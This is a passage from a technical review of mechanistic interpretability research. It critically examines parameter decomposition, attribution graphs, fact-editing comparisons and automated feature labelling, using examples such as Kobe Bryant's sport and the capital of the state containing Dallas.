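| Bryant, (0.6, 0.8) | (2.6, 2.2) | (0, 2.2) |
| A name at right angles to Bryant, (0.8, −0.6) | (1.8, −0.4) | (1.8, −0.4) |
| A name that partly overlaps with Bryant, (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (1.44, 1) |

The edit removes everything the matrix wrote towards "basketball" for Bryant, and it doesn't affect the name at right angles to his. But the overlapping name loses over half of its push towards "basketball". The edit will also affect other basketball players if their activations are similar to Bryant's, which we can't determine from the formula alone.

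This kind of edit is a good check on whether the decomposition invented a subcomponent. If it had, the original matrix would usually write very little along the subcomponent's two directions, so $\hat{u}^{\top} W \hat{v}$ would be close to zero and the edit would do almost nothing. In Christensen and Smith's experiment, the edits greatly reduced the probability of the right sport, so the original weights must do something important along these directions.

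However, the edit can remove more than the subcomponent. If the decomposition of the matrix above contained the subcomponent $2\hat{u}\hat{v}^{\top}$, subtracting it would leave a push of 0.6 towards "basketball" from other subcomponents, whereas the edit would remove all 2.6. The experiment therefore tests a pair of directions that SPD found, but not whether SPD divided the matrix correctly.

### The subcomponents for Bryant and Woods

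Christensen and Smith found 96 active subcomponents across the two sentences, which they describe as a 99% reduction in size from the whole model. They add that an attention layer with no active query or key subcomponents still runs and attends equally to every token. The model may therefore need more than these 96 subcomponents, so they don't compare the number with results from pruning methods.

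GPT-2 splits "Kobe" into smaller pieces, including "obe". In the first MLP layer (layer 0), one subcomponent was active only on "obe", another only on "Bryant" and a third only on "Woods". Suppressing the "Woods" subcomponent made "golf" much less likely, and suppressing the "obe" and "Bryant" subcomponents made "basketball" much less likely. Each edit had a much larger effect on the fact about its own athlete than on the other facts.

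For Bryant, they had to suppress both subcomponents to get the largest effect. They suggest that "Kobe" by itself is strongly associated with basketball, whereas "Tiger" usually isn't a name. This is plausible, but a model that identifies people from both parts of their names would behave the same way.

Christensen and Smith also tested the fact in reverse. After the edit, the model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods". They take this as a sign that they had suppressed only the link from athlete to sport, which would agree with earlier evidence that language models store the two directions of a fact separately.

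But we should expect this result even if the subcomponent only helps the model recognise Woods. The subcomponent is active on the word "Woods", which the reverse prompt doesn't contain. The model only has to produce the name, and editing how the first MLP layer processes "Woods" as an input needn't affect that.

### A fact or a name?

There is a more general reason to doubt that these subcomponents are specific to sport. The two sentences have about 15 tokens between them, so each weight matrix receives only about 15 different activation vectors, in a space of at least 768 dimensions. Unless some of these vectors happen to be combinations of others, we can choose a read direction $v_i$ for each vector $x_i$ that responds to it and ignores all the others:

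$$v_i^{\top} x_i = 1, \qquad v_i^{\top} x_j = 0 \ \text{ for } j \neq i$$

Any matrix can then be written as

$$W = \sum_i (W x_i)\, v_i^{\top} + R, \qquad R\,x_i = 0 \ \text{ for all } i$$

Each term of the sum is a rank-1 subcomponent that reproduces the matrix's entire output at one token. The remainder $R$ contributes nothing on these two sentences and splits into rank-1 subcomponents with an importance of zero. Together, the subcomponents add up to the original weights. Random masks don't change the output, because the other subcomponents have no effect at a given token whether they are on or off. This decomposition needs at most one active subcomponent per token in each matrix, and it exists for almost any matrix, whatever the model has learned.

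We don't know whether SPD found a solution of this kind, but such a solution would look a lot like Christensen and Smith's result. A subcomponent would be active only on "Bryant", and suppressing it would disrupt most of what the matrix does there, including anything the matrix contributes about who Bryant is, not just his sport. The real situation is messier because masks in earlier layers slightly change the activations that later layers receive, although this matters less in the first layer.

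Researchers could check this by computing $(W x_i)\,v_i^{\top}$ for "Bryant" directly from the activations, without training anything, and suppressing it in the same way. If "basketball" became just as unlikely, SPD would have added little beyond identifying which token and which layer matter. Christensen and Smith compared SPD with a simple low-rank approximation of the weights on the toy task, and SPD needed fewer parts. They report no such baseline for GPT-2.

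The dataset also limits what SPD can separate. In an online discussion of their newer method, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that it would have trouble separating circuits that the model always uses at the same time. In the Bryant sentence, the model may recognise a name, identify an athlete and recall a sport all at the same token. Neither of the two sentences requires one of these steps without the others, so the data give no basis for SPD to assign them to different subcomponents.

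Tests on other prompts could separate these possibilities. The table shows what should happen after suppressing both Bryant subcomponents, depending on what they do.

| Prompt about | If they link Bryant to basketball | If they identify Bryant | If they carry "basketball" for many players | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryant's sport | changes | changes | changes | yes |
| Woods's sport | stays | stays | stays | yes |
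| Michael Jordan's sport | stays | stays | changes | no |
| Bryant's birthplace | stays | changes | stays | no |
| The city where Bryant Park is | stays | may change | stays | no |

The two tests that Christensen and Smith report have the same expected result in all three columns. They asked for each athlete's sport but not his birthplace, so they covered only half of the four-prompt test for a claim about a single fact. They also don't report a test on a second basketball player or a second golfer.

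Each missing test would need only a few more runs of a small model, although researchers would first have to find facts about Bryant that GPT-2 small recalls, which may not include his birthplace. They should also check whether the model's answers to the original sentences depend on the person's name. Christensen and Smith don't report what GPT-2 small predicts after "He plays the sport of", so "basketball" may just be its default answer.

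### The hundred control sentences

Christensen and Smith also tested their edits on 100 other sentences, written by OpenAI's GPT-5, to show that the edits don't just fit the two examples. They don't report checking that GPT-2 small can complete these sentences, so the sentences may be true without being known facts for this model.

Some of the 30 sentences they print may be poor tests of knowledge. Some contain their own answer, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China". Others end in a word that takes little knowledge to predict, such as "Usain Bolt is the fastest man in the world" and "The Beatles were a British rock band". One is missing a word and places the Statue of Liberty "in New City". If GPT-2 small gives "City" a low probability both before and after the edit, we can't tell from that sentence whether the edit damaged the model's knowledge.

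The printed sentences also include few close controls. None mentions Bryant, Woods, basketball or golf. Three are about other athletes, but they end in "player" (Serena Williams and Cristiano Ronaldo) or "world" (Usain Bolt), not the name of a sport. A score based on the last word would not show any damage to what the model knows about tennis or soccer.

The set is still useful as a check for general damage, but it can't replace tests on closely related facts, as Meng and colleagues' results for MEND showed.

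### Does the first layer store the sport?

Christensen and Smith conclude that some facts may originate in the first MLP layer. When they ran causal tracing on both sentences, restoring MLP outputs helped from layer 0 to layer 5. They think the link between athlete and sport is present after layer 0, and that attention moves it towards the end of the sentence after layer 5.

The tracing results fit this account but don't favour it over the alternative. If layer 0 only helps establish that the text is about Bryant, restoring its output would also bring back "basketball", because the later layers could then look up his sport. Meng and colleagues found evidence that layers divide the task in this way in GPT-2 XL when they held the later MLPs at their corrupted outputs. Christensen and Smith don't report this experiment for GPT-2 small.

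They did try removing entire MLP layers while the model completed the Bryant sentence. The model still gave the answer when they set the layer where the fact is easiest to edit to zero, which they say shows "conclusively that the fact does not live there". This is good evidence that the model doesn't depend on that layer alone. But "conclusively" is too strong, because the model could store the fact in several layers, or other layers could compensate for the missing one. The experiment also can't show whether layer 0 stores the fact, because removing layer 0 breaks the model.

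An interchange intervention would be more informative than another ablation. Researchers could take the value along the write direction $\hat{u}$ at the end of a golfer's name and insert it at "Bryant". If this value carries the sport, the model should output "golf", and inserting the value from another basketball player should leave the original answer unchanged. If the value identifies Bryant, swapping it is more likely to disrupt the model's answers about him in general, including his birthplace.

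SPD had a technical fault that may have affected these results. The function that produced the importances could return slightly negative values. In one case, SPD seemed to split one mechanism into several, and Bushnaq and colleagues later traced this to the function. Christensen and Smith used a function of the same type, but nobody has reported whether their subcomponents change without it.

### Searching for the worst masks

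In May 2026, Goodfire, an interpretability company, published the 67-million-parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues on its website. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), addresses one weakness of SPD. They point out that nobody who had applied SPD, including Christensen and Smith, had measured whether the output is preserved under the worst possible choice of masks.

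VPD still uses random masks, but it also searches for masks that change the output as much as possible. The search can only weaken a subcomponent as far as its importance allows. In the earlier example, where one subcomponent adds 10 to the logit for "golf" and an unimportant one subtracts 10, a successful search would set the second one's mask to 1, so the cheat would fail every time instead of occasionally. VPD also adds a loss that penalises subcomponents for being important on many tokens, which discourages combining unrelated mechanisms in one subcomponent.

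This search wouldn't rule out a decomposition with one subcomponent per token if the dataset had only two sentences. The unimportant subcomponents in that decomposition have no effect at any strength, so the search would find no bad masks. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring the output to stay the same under every combination of masks rules out a similar lookup table, with one component for every input. Their argument holds when there are many more inputs than dimensions, because components made for different inputs then interfere with each other. They decomposed their model using a large and varied text dataset, so the argument is much stronger for VPD than it would be for two sentences.

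VPD decomposed the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 10,000 were ever noticeably important, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token. Repeating the decomposition with between half and four times as many subcomponents available hardly changed the number in use. By contrast, the number of features in use in transcoders grew almost in proportion to the number available. This suggests that VPD doesn't keep splitting the model into narrower parts just because more subcomponents are available.

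VPD is still far from passing its own test. The table shows how much the output changed when Bushnaq and colleagues searched longer for bad masks.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Removing supposedly unimportant subcomponents completely changes what the model predicts when a long search determines what to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness isn't the right goal, since a search can add up many tiny effects that a useful explanation would leave out, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. Random masks also raise the model's prediction loss, from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model reached after about 27% of its training.

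An example from Bushnaq and colleagues shows why a correct answer isn't enough to validate a small set of subcomponents. The model had to close an angled bracket after "< u, v". They searched for the subcomponents it needs and found 14, which gave the right answer when each mask was equal to the subcomponent's importance. When they searched for bad masks instead, the set failed completely. Christensen and Smith's 96 subcomponents passed a test with random masks and partial losses, but we don't know how they would do against a search for bad masks, which is a harder test.

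Bushnaq and colleagues haven't tested VPD on a factual association. In their closest experiment, they edited how the model completes emoticons. They chose a subcomponent in the third layer that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its write direction with one that favours the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

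Bushnaq and colleagues measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon and, separately, on text across the whole dataset. For comparison, they trained a low-rank change to the same matrix, a standard technique called LoRA. With 10 training examples, LoRA did less damage than the manual edit to text near the emoticons but more across the dataset. With 947 examples, it did less damage on both measures. They call the task "cherry picked" because they chose it after noticing that the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

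The manual edit shows that a researcher can use a subcomponent to change a behaviour predictably. But as with ROME, a successful edit doesn't show that the model normally produces the behaviour at that location. Bushnaq and colleagues edited only one subcomponent, and several others in the same matrix were also active on the first characters of emoticons.

### Linking weights to features

In September 2026, Cao and colleagues reported much better edits with a different method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). It trains an SAE and a parameter decomposition together, pairing each subcomponent with its own feature. A subcomponent is on exactly when its feature is active. Training requires the features to reproduce the model's activations and the active subcomponents to reproduce the weight matrix's output. ASPD can thus learn from the matrix it is decomposing, whereas VPD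 learns partly from the model's final output, which gives a weaker signal in a deep model.

ASPD drops two of VPD's training losses because Cao and colleagues found that they had mixed or negative effects. One trained the subcomponents to add up to the original weights, and the other trained them to survive removal in every combination. Both were supposed to stop a decomposition from introducing mechanisms that the original model doesn't have.

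To compare how precisely one can edit a model with each method, they decomposed one matrix in each of three models and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a separate SAE on the matrix's output, so that ASPD's own features wouldn't be used to grade it.
2. They picked a target feature of this SAE and estimated which subcomponents affect it most.
3. They removed up to 50 of these subcomponents from the weight matrix and ran the model on a million tokens.
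4. They divided the change in the target feature by the change in the other features, which gives a localisation score.
5. They divided this score by the score for removing the same number of random subcomponents.

A final ratio of 1 means that the chosen subcomponents did no better than randomly picked ones. The table shows results for edits with a single target feature. The last column gives the localisation score before the comparison with random edits.

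| Method | GPT-2 small, ratio | Gemma-2-2B, ratio | Qwen-3-8B, ratio | Qwen-3-8B, localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 0.053 |
| Transcoder, treated as a parameter decomposition | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 0.050 |
| VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.020 |

On Qwen-3-8B, ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as localised as random ones, while VPD's were slightly less localised than random ones. These ratios exaggerate the difference between the methods because each method has its own random baseline. Dividing each method's localisation score by its ratio suggests that random edits scored about 0.008 with ASPD and about 0.02 with VPD and the transcoder. Compared directly, ASPD's edits were less than three times as localised as VPD's and hardly more localised than the transcoder's.

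Cao and colleagues also trained the VPD baseline themselves, on models far larger than the one Bushnaq and colleagues developed it on, and it may not have worked properly. In a separate test, a language model had to pick out the one text that didn't belong with four others on which a subcomponent was active. With VPD's subcomponents, it chose correctly 20% of the time for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B; random guessing would score 20%. Cao and colleagues tried to improve VPD by adding their own training signal and ignoring weakly important subcomponents, but its scores remained close to chance. Bushnaq and colleagues had found VPD competitive with transcoders in a similar test on their own small model. Either VPD doesn't scale to larger models or it needs different training settings there, and the comparison can't show which.

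The edits were also never tested on facts. A high ratio means that removing some subcomponents mainly affects one SAE feature, but nobody has shown that the model itself uses these features. An edit could precisely change a "basketball" feature without changing the model's answers about Kobe Bryant, because other parts of the model may produce those answers.

Researchers could test existing decompositions on known facts. Cao and colleagues decomposed a matrix from the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the layer where Christensen and Smith found their subcomponents, but used two billion tokens instead of two sentences. With that much text, a subcomponent for Bryant's sport would have had a chance to separate from one that recognises his name. Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 of the model's attention and MLP matrices together, into 442,368 subcomponents. Researchers could look for subcomponents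 that are active on "Bryant", suppress them in the original weights, and ask the model about his sport, other facts about him and the sports of other players. If every subcomponent that affects "basketball" also affects the other facts about Bryant, the first layer probably helps to identify him and later layers supply his sport.

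## Can known facts check a traced circuit?

To find out whether GPT-2 small first recognises Bryant and then looks up his sport, researchers need to see how the model's parts pass information to each other. They try to show this with an attribution graph, which contains the features active on one prompt and an edge wherever one feature contributes to another or to the output. With a single known fact, researchers know only what the two ends of the graph should be, but a question that combines two known facts also suggests a middle step. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model would presumably work out that the state is Texas. Researchers can check whether Texas appears in the graph and whether changing it changes the answer.

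### How to build an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing*, which the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025, starts from a CLT, which works as follows at each layer $\ell$:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the CLT's reconstruction of the MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero.

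If one simply runs the model with the CLT in place of its MLPs, errors build up from layer to layer. In an 18-layer test model, the largest CLT preserved the most likely next token on only about half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore build a corrected version for each prompt they study:

1. They run the original model and record the difference between each MLP's real output and the CLT's copy. They add this difference back as an error term.
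2. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values from this run. They do the same with the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise its activations.
3. They compute the edges. With everything else frozen, features affect each other linearly until the threshold applies, so the contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

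$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $w_{s \to t}$ is the total strength of the direct paths between the two, and $h_t$ is the target's value before the threshold.

4. They remove features and edges with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by 20%.
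5. They sort the remaining features by hand into groups with similar roles, called supernodes.

Suppose a "Texas" feature has a value of 5 before the threshold. The graph might attribute 4 of this to features for Dallas, 0.7 to features for the word "state" and 0.3 to error terms.

The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model on its prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the graph is right. The two could still respond differently when a researcher changes a feature. The error terms also have no incoming edges, so the graph can't explain them. Since attention stays frozen, the graph can show what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to "Dallas".

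### Why two steps are better than one

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", which it gives a 65% probability. Its graph has two main paths. One leads from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and the other leads from Jordan to features about basketball. Suppressing either the Jordan features or the sport features strongly affected the logit for "basketball" but affected the other group less, which supports the idea that the paths are separate. But the fact itself doesn't require two paths, so if the graph had shown only one, knowing the right answer couldn't have revealed a mistake.

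A two-step question adds an intermediate answer to check. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". It calls Stevie Wonder the bridge entity, because the model can identify him first and then recall his mother. His name is in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a feature for him can't simply be a response to a word in the text. The same is true of Texas in the question about Dallas.

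### Swapping Texas for California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 30 million features. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas contributed to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

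They then tested the graph on the original model by suppressing groups of features, setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. They had named and grouped the features beforehand, so they couldn't adjust the names to fit the results. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals in general, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model's answer was no longer a capital.

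In the most informative test, Lindsey and colleagues swapped one state's features for another's. They identified a group of features for California from the same question about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features on the question about Dallas and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce this answer. They also swapped in places that aren't US states, and some of these swaps needed a stronger intervention.

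The effects on other features are weaker evidence than they look. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so the researchers choose a range of layers for each intervention and block its indirect effects within that range. The changes they measure there agree with the graph's direct edges by construction. Only changes beyond that range can contradict the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues regard the model's final answer as the most important check.

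The Dallas graph is also one of the successes that Lindsey and colleagues chose to publish. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample.

### Does the answer really go through Texas?

Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the state's capital, but these facts don't determine how a model gets from one city to the other. Many texts mention Dallas and Austin together, so a model could link them directly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both this shortcut and two-step reasoning through Texas.

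The swap can't show how much each route contributes. As an invented example, suppose the Texas route adds 4 to the logit for "Austin" and a direct link from Dallas adds 3. California features, once active, would add 4 to the logit for "Sacramento", and the logit for every other capital stays at 0.

| Change to the state features | Austin | Sacramento | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 | Austin |
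| Texas set to zero | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 | Austin |
| Texas set to minus its normal value | −4 + 3 = −1 | 0 | another capital |
| Texas set to zero, California activated | 0 + 3 = 3 | 4 | Sacramento |

The swap succeeds even though over 40% of the evidence for "Austin" does not go through Texas. Reversing the Texas features also changes the answer, because it cancels the direct link too. Only setting the features to zero reveals that link, and only if the researcher has found all the Texas features. Otherwise, any they missed would look like a direct link.

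The presence of Texas features isn't enough either, because they may activate whenever the prompt mentions Dallas. Researchers could check this with a question that doesn't depend on the state, such as who the mayor of Dallas is. If the features are just as active on that question, their presence shows only that the model associates the two places. Swapping the Texas features for California ones should then change the model's answer about the capital but not its answer about the mayor.

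Researchers can also make a shortcut less likely by asking about small towns instead of Dallas, because few texts will mention a small town together with its state's capital. The model must still know which state the town is in, so researchers can first test the two steps separately, by asking for the town's state and for that state's capital.

### One hundred capitals

Patel, Zhang and Hu (August 2026) went beyond single examples in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, using 100 questions of this kind. Half had a US state as the intermediate step and half had another country, as in "The capital of the country containing Munich is". They traced Gemma-2-2B with ordinary single-layer transcoders instead of a CLT and pruned each graph to its 40 to 80 most influential features. GPT-5 mini, a language model from OpenAI, then described each feature and sorted the features into named groups,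 for about five cents per graph.

A question counted as a success if the name of one of the groups matched the state or country, which happened for 97 of the 100 questions. Patel and colleagues examined the other three graphs themselves and found that two contained features for the intermediate step that GPT-5 mini had failed to group, while the third contained no features for that step.

Patel and colleagues also changed the features in the groups they had found. Setting a group's features to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely, whether or not the model had originally answered the question correctly. So the groups do affect the answer, but the researchers don't report swapping one state for another, which would have tested whether a group specifically represents Texas. A group that helps the model recall capitals in general could produce the same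 results.

The 97% is hard to interpret as an accuracy rate. Patel and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the question and the model's three most likely answers when it named the groups. Anyone who reads "the state containing Dallas" and "Austin" can guess that the missing step is Texas. They instructed GPT-5 mini to base the names on the feature descriptions, but they don't report a test that withheld the question. They also don't report how often the procedure finds a "Texas" group for questions about Dallas that don't require one.

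With some questions, we can't distinguish the intermediate step from the answer. For example, if the question is about the capital of the country containing Cancún, the intermediate step is Mexico and the answer is Mexico City, so a feature that promotes the word "Mexico" could belong to either. Questions about the capital of Oklahoma, which is Oklahoma City, would have the same problem.

The single graph without an intermediate step is ambiguous too. The model may have taken a shortcut, in which case the graph correctly omits the step. Or the transcoders may have failed to capture the features for that step, or pruning may have removed them. We would need to know the model's mechanism to say whether this graph is a failure.

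### The same question in neurons

If Texas is a real step in the computation, researchers should be able to find it without a transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested this in *ADAG* (April 2026), using the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each important neuron, their system calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely answer. It sorts neurons with similar results into 64 groups, and language models write a label for each group.

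Arora and colleagues set one group of neurons at a time to zero and recorded the model's most likely next words. The table shows the results for three questions about state capitals. For comparison, the third column gives the range the correct answer stayed in after they removed most of the other groups.

| Correct answer | Group removed | Correct answer, most other groups removed | Correct answer, this group removed | Other likely words |
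|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | "Dallas Texas" | 94–97% | 52.7% | Oklahoma (22.1%), Atlanta (11.8%) |
| Sacramento | "Los Angeles California" | 93–95% | 89.1% | Los (7.3%) |
| Atlanta | "Georgia Savannah" | 24–39% | 5.5% | Georgia (75.8%), Columbia (4.9%) |

The first result fits the two-step account. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, the model still predicted a capital, but with much less certainty about the state ("Oklahoma" is probably the start of "Oklahoma City"). "Austin" was still the most likely answer. Its remaining probability could come from a direct link between Dallas and Austin or from Texas neurons outside the group, and the experiment can't show which.

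Removing the "Los Angeles California" group hardly affected the probability of "Sacramento". Removing a group with the more general label "state capitals broad" had almost the same effect, reducing the probability to 89.5%. So a group can have a label that names the right city and state without mattering much for the answer. Lindsey and colleagues' account may still be correct for this question, since other neurons could carry the same information.

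The model usually began its answer to the third question with "Georgia". It may have found the state but not the capital, or it may have been starting a longer sentence. The question is therefore a poor test of the second step, and a filter for known facts would have excluded it.

ADAG's "Dallas Texas" group also combines two steps that the test needs to separate, so removing it could stop the model from recognising the city or from using the state. In earlier work on the same model, researchers sorted the neurons by hand into separate "Dallas" and "Texas" groups. One could repeat the test with those groups, setting only the Texas neurons to zero or to their values on a question about a city in California.

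### Editing a fact and comparing the graphs

A question with a known intermediate step lets researchers check a graph after they have labelled its features. In September 2026, Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, proposed using a known fact earlier, to choose which features to look at. They edit one fact in the model, trace the same prompt before and after, and look for features whose role has changed. They used Gemma-2-2B and a public CLT with 426,000 features. Their main example moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, in five steps:

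1. They edit the model with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several MLP layers, here layers 3 to 10. The edited model should answer "Rome" when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in.

2. They build one graph for the original model and one for the edited model, using the same CLT for both. For each feature $n$ at a given token, they compare its activation $a_n$ and its influence $I_n$, which is the share of the answer's attribution that flows through it. The answer is "Paris" in the original graph and "Rome" in the edited one.

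3. They calculate how much each activation changed relative to its larger value:

$$\delta_n = \frac{a_n^{\text{edited}} - a_n^{\text{original}}}{\max(a_n^{\text{edited}},\, a_n^{\text{original}})}$$

A value of 1 means the feature was inactive before the edit and active after it, while −1 means it disappeared.

4. They estimate how much features change when the fact in question hasn't. For this they use CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, which here would ask about other things in Paris. The edit should leave those answers alone, so any changes in activation serve as a null. A feature passes if its activation changes by more than 99% of the features on these prompts do.

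5. They rank the features on each side by $|\delta_n| \times |\Delta I_n|$, where $\Delta I_n$ is the change in influence. The features that appeared are candidates for "Rome", and those that disappeared are candidates for "Paris".

The fourth step matters because, over 500 edits of CounterFact facts, an average of 94.4% of the features in the edited graph were new, too many for a list of them to help find a fact. With the null filter, 14.0% of the edited graph remained on the side of the new answer, and 3.2% of the original graph remained on the side of the old one.

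The unfiltered figures also suggest how much the edit disturbs the graph. Friedman and Song report that 27.2% of the original graph's features disappeared, so the remaining 72.8% must be the 5.6% of the edited graph's features that weren't new. If these averages describe a typical edit, the edited graph has about 13 times as many active features as the original, and even the 14.0% that pass the filter outnumber all the features in the original graph.

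### Do the selected features matter?

For the Eiffel Tower, many of the selected features look relevant. One that disappeared is most active on a text about the Louvre in Paris, and another on a text about the events of 1789. Those that appeared include features for Roman antiquity, for Romulus and Remus, and for rival popes in Rome and Avignon. But the second-highest feature on the "Rome" side was also near the top for 11 of the 24 other edits that Friedman and Song examined, and its examples have no clear theme. They suspect it responds to the editing method rather than the fact, and they advise users to discount features that recur across unrelated edits.

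To test the features causally, Friedman and Song returned to the unedited model. They simultaneously activated the top 5% of the features that had appeared and measured how much this raised the logit for the new answer relative to the average logit. They also suppressed the top 5% of those that had disappeared and measured the effect on the old answer. For comparison, they did the same with the same number of features chosen only by their influence in the graph. The table gives the results for 24 edits.

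| Test | Null filter | Change in logit, Circuit-Diff | Change in logit, influence ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the new answer | no | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Adding the new answer | yes | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Suppressing the old answer | no | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Suppressing the old answer | yes | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Circuit-Diff was clearly better than the influence ranking at adding the new answer. At suppressing the old one, it was about equal without the filter and worse with the filter. This is a serious weakness, because the features behind the old answer are the ones that could show how the model recalls the original fact. The influence ranking also has the advantage of not needing an edit.

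Its advantage in adding the new answer may also come partly from how the features were chosen. The features that appeared are inactive in the unedited model, so activating them always changes something. The influence ranking can select features that are already active, and setting one of these close to its current value changes little. Friedman and Song matched the number of features in the two sets but not the size of the change.

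Friedman and Song also used strong interventions. For each set, they report the best result from a range of strengths, up to eight times a feature's normal activation and, for suppression, with the sign reversed. A logit drop of 42 is far more than is needed to stop a model from answering "Paris". Interventions this strong can lower the answer's logit even if the model barely relies on the features being changed.

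### The edit damages the measuring instrument

Friedman and Song did not retrain the model or the CLT to fit each other after an edit. The CLT learned to copy the original model's MLPs, and MEMIT changes the weights of those MLPs. They measured how well the CLT still fit with the replacement score, which is the share of the path from prompt to answer that runs through features instead of error terms. On the edited prompts, the score fell by about 0.3, to 0.47. In the Eiffel Tower example it was 0.49, so roughly half of the path to "Rome" in the edited model runs through error terms, which nobody can interpret.

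The score hardly changed on the neighbourhood prompts, which suggests the edit was precise but also limits what the null filter can remove. The filter estimates normal variation from prompts on which the CLT still works well, so it can't remove features that become active only because the CLT no longer fits the edited prompt.

Friedman and Song trained the CLT further on the edited model's activations for Wikipedia articles, but the replacement score barely recovered. One edited fact hardly changes how the model processes ordinary text, so the CLT already copied the edited model well enough on the articles, and training stopped after 100 steps. More edits make the fit worse. The score fell to 0.36 with ten edited facts in one model, so they edit only one fact at a time.

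A better control for this damage would be a second edit of the same prompt that places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid instead of Rome, using the same layers and a change of about the same size. Features that appear after both edits probably reflect the editing method or the CLT's poor fit, while those that appear only after the Rome edit are better candidates for representing the new answer.

### A new fact may take a new route

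Even with a perfect CLT, Circuit-Diff would show how the edited model produces "Rome", which may differ from how the original model produced "Paris". Hase and colleagues' results imply that an edit can override a fact from a layer that doesn't store it. In the Eiffel Tower example, many features appeared at the last token of the subject in layers 7 to 10, which are among the layers Friedman and Song had set MEMIT to edit. The features' location is therefore weak evidence of where the model stores facts.

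The features that disappeared were mostly in layers 15 to 25 at the end of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer. They would probably disappear after any change that stops the model from answering "Paris", wherever the original fact is stored. These features may help explain how the model expresses the answer, but not how the model looked up the fact.

Researchers could check how much of the new route the original model already uses by tracing that model on "The Colosseum is located in the city of", provided it recalls this fact. The original model is unedited, so the CLT should fit it as well as usual. If the late features for Rome match those in the edited graph, the edited model probably expresses "Rome" the way the original does. Features that appear only in the edited graph would more likely come from the edit or from the CLT's poorer fit to the edited model.

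## What goes wrong when a feature is named without a causal test?

In the Eiffel Tower example, Friedman and Song judged many features relevant based on the texts that activate them most, such as one about the Louvre. Most features get their names this way. A name can describe the texts accurately and still mislead readers about what the feature does. For example, a feature may be active whenever a text mentions Paris but have no effect on whether the model places Paris in France.

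### How a feature gets its label

SAEs have too many features for people to examine by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels:

1. They run the model under study on a large collection of texts and record where each feature is active.
2. They show another language model the texts with the strongest activations and ask it for a short description.
3. They give a language model this description, but not the activations, and ask it to predict where the feature is active in other texts. The label's score measures how accurate the predictions are.

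*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) describes three versions of the last step. In simulation, the language model predicts how active the feature is, and the score depends on how well the predictions correlate with the real activations. In detection, the model predicts which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it receives texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens activate the feature. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use one of the other two.

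A neuron description can score well on a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples, yet be wrong about most of the texts it is used to flag. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports such a test on a language model designed to keep most of its neurons inactive. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons and used each description to classify 20 new examples, 10 that activated the neuron and 10 that didn't. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 50% for guessing. But most texts don't activate a given neuron. Suppose a neuron is active in 1% of texts and GPT-4o-mini is right about 86.6% of both kinds. Among 10,000 texts, it would correctly flag about 87 and wrongly flag about 1,327, so only about 6% of the flagged texts would activate the neuron.

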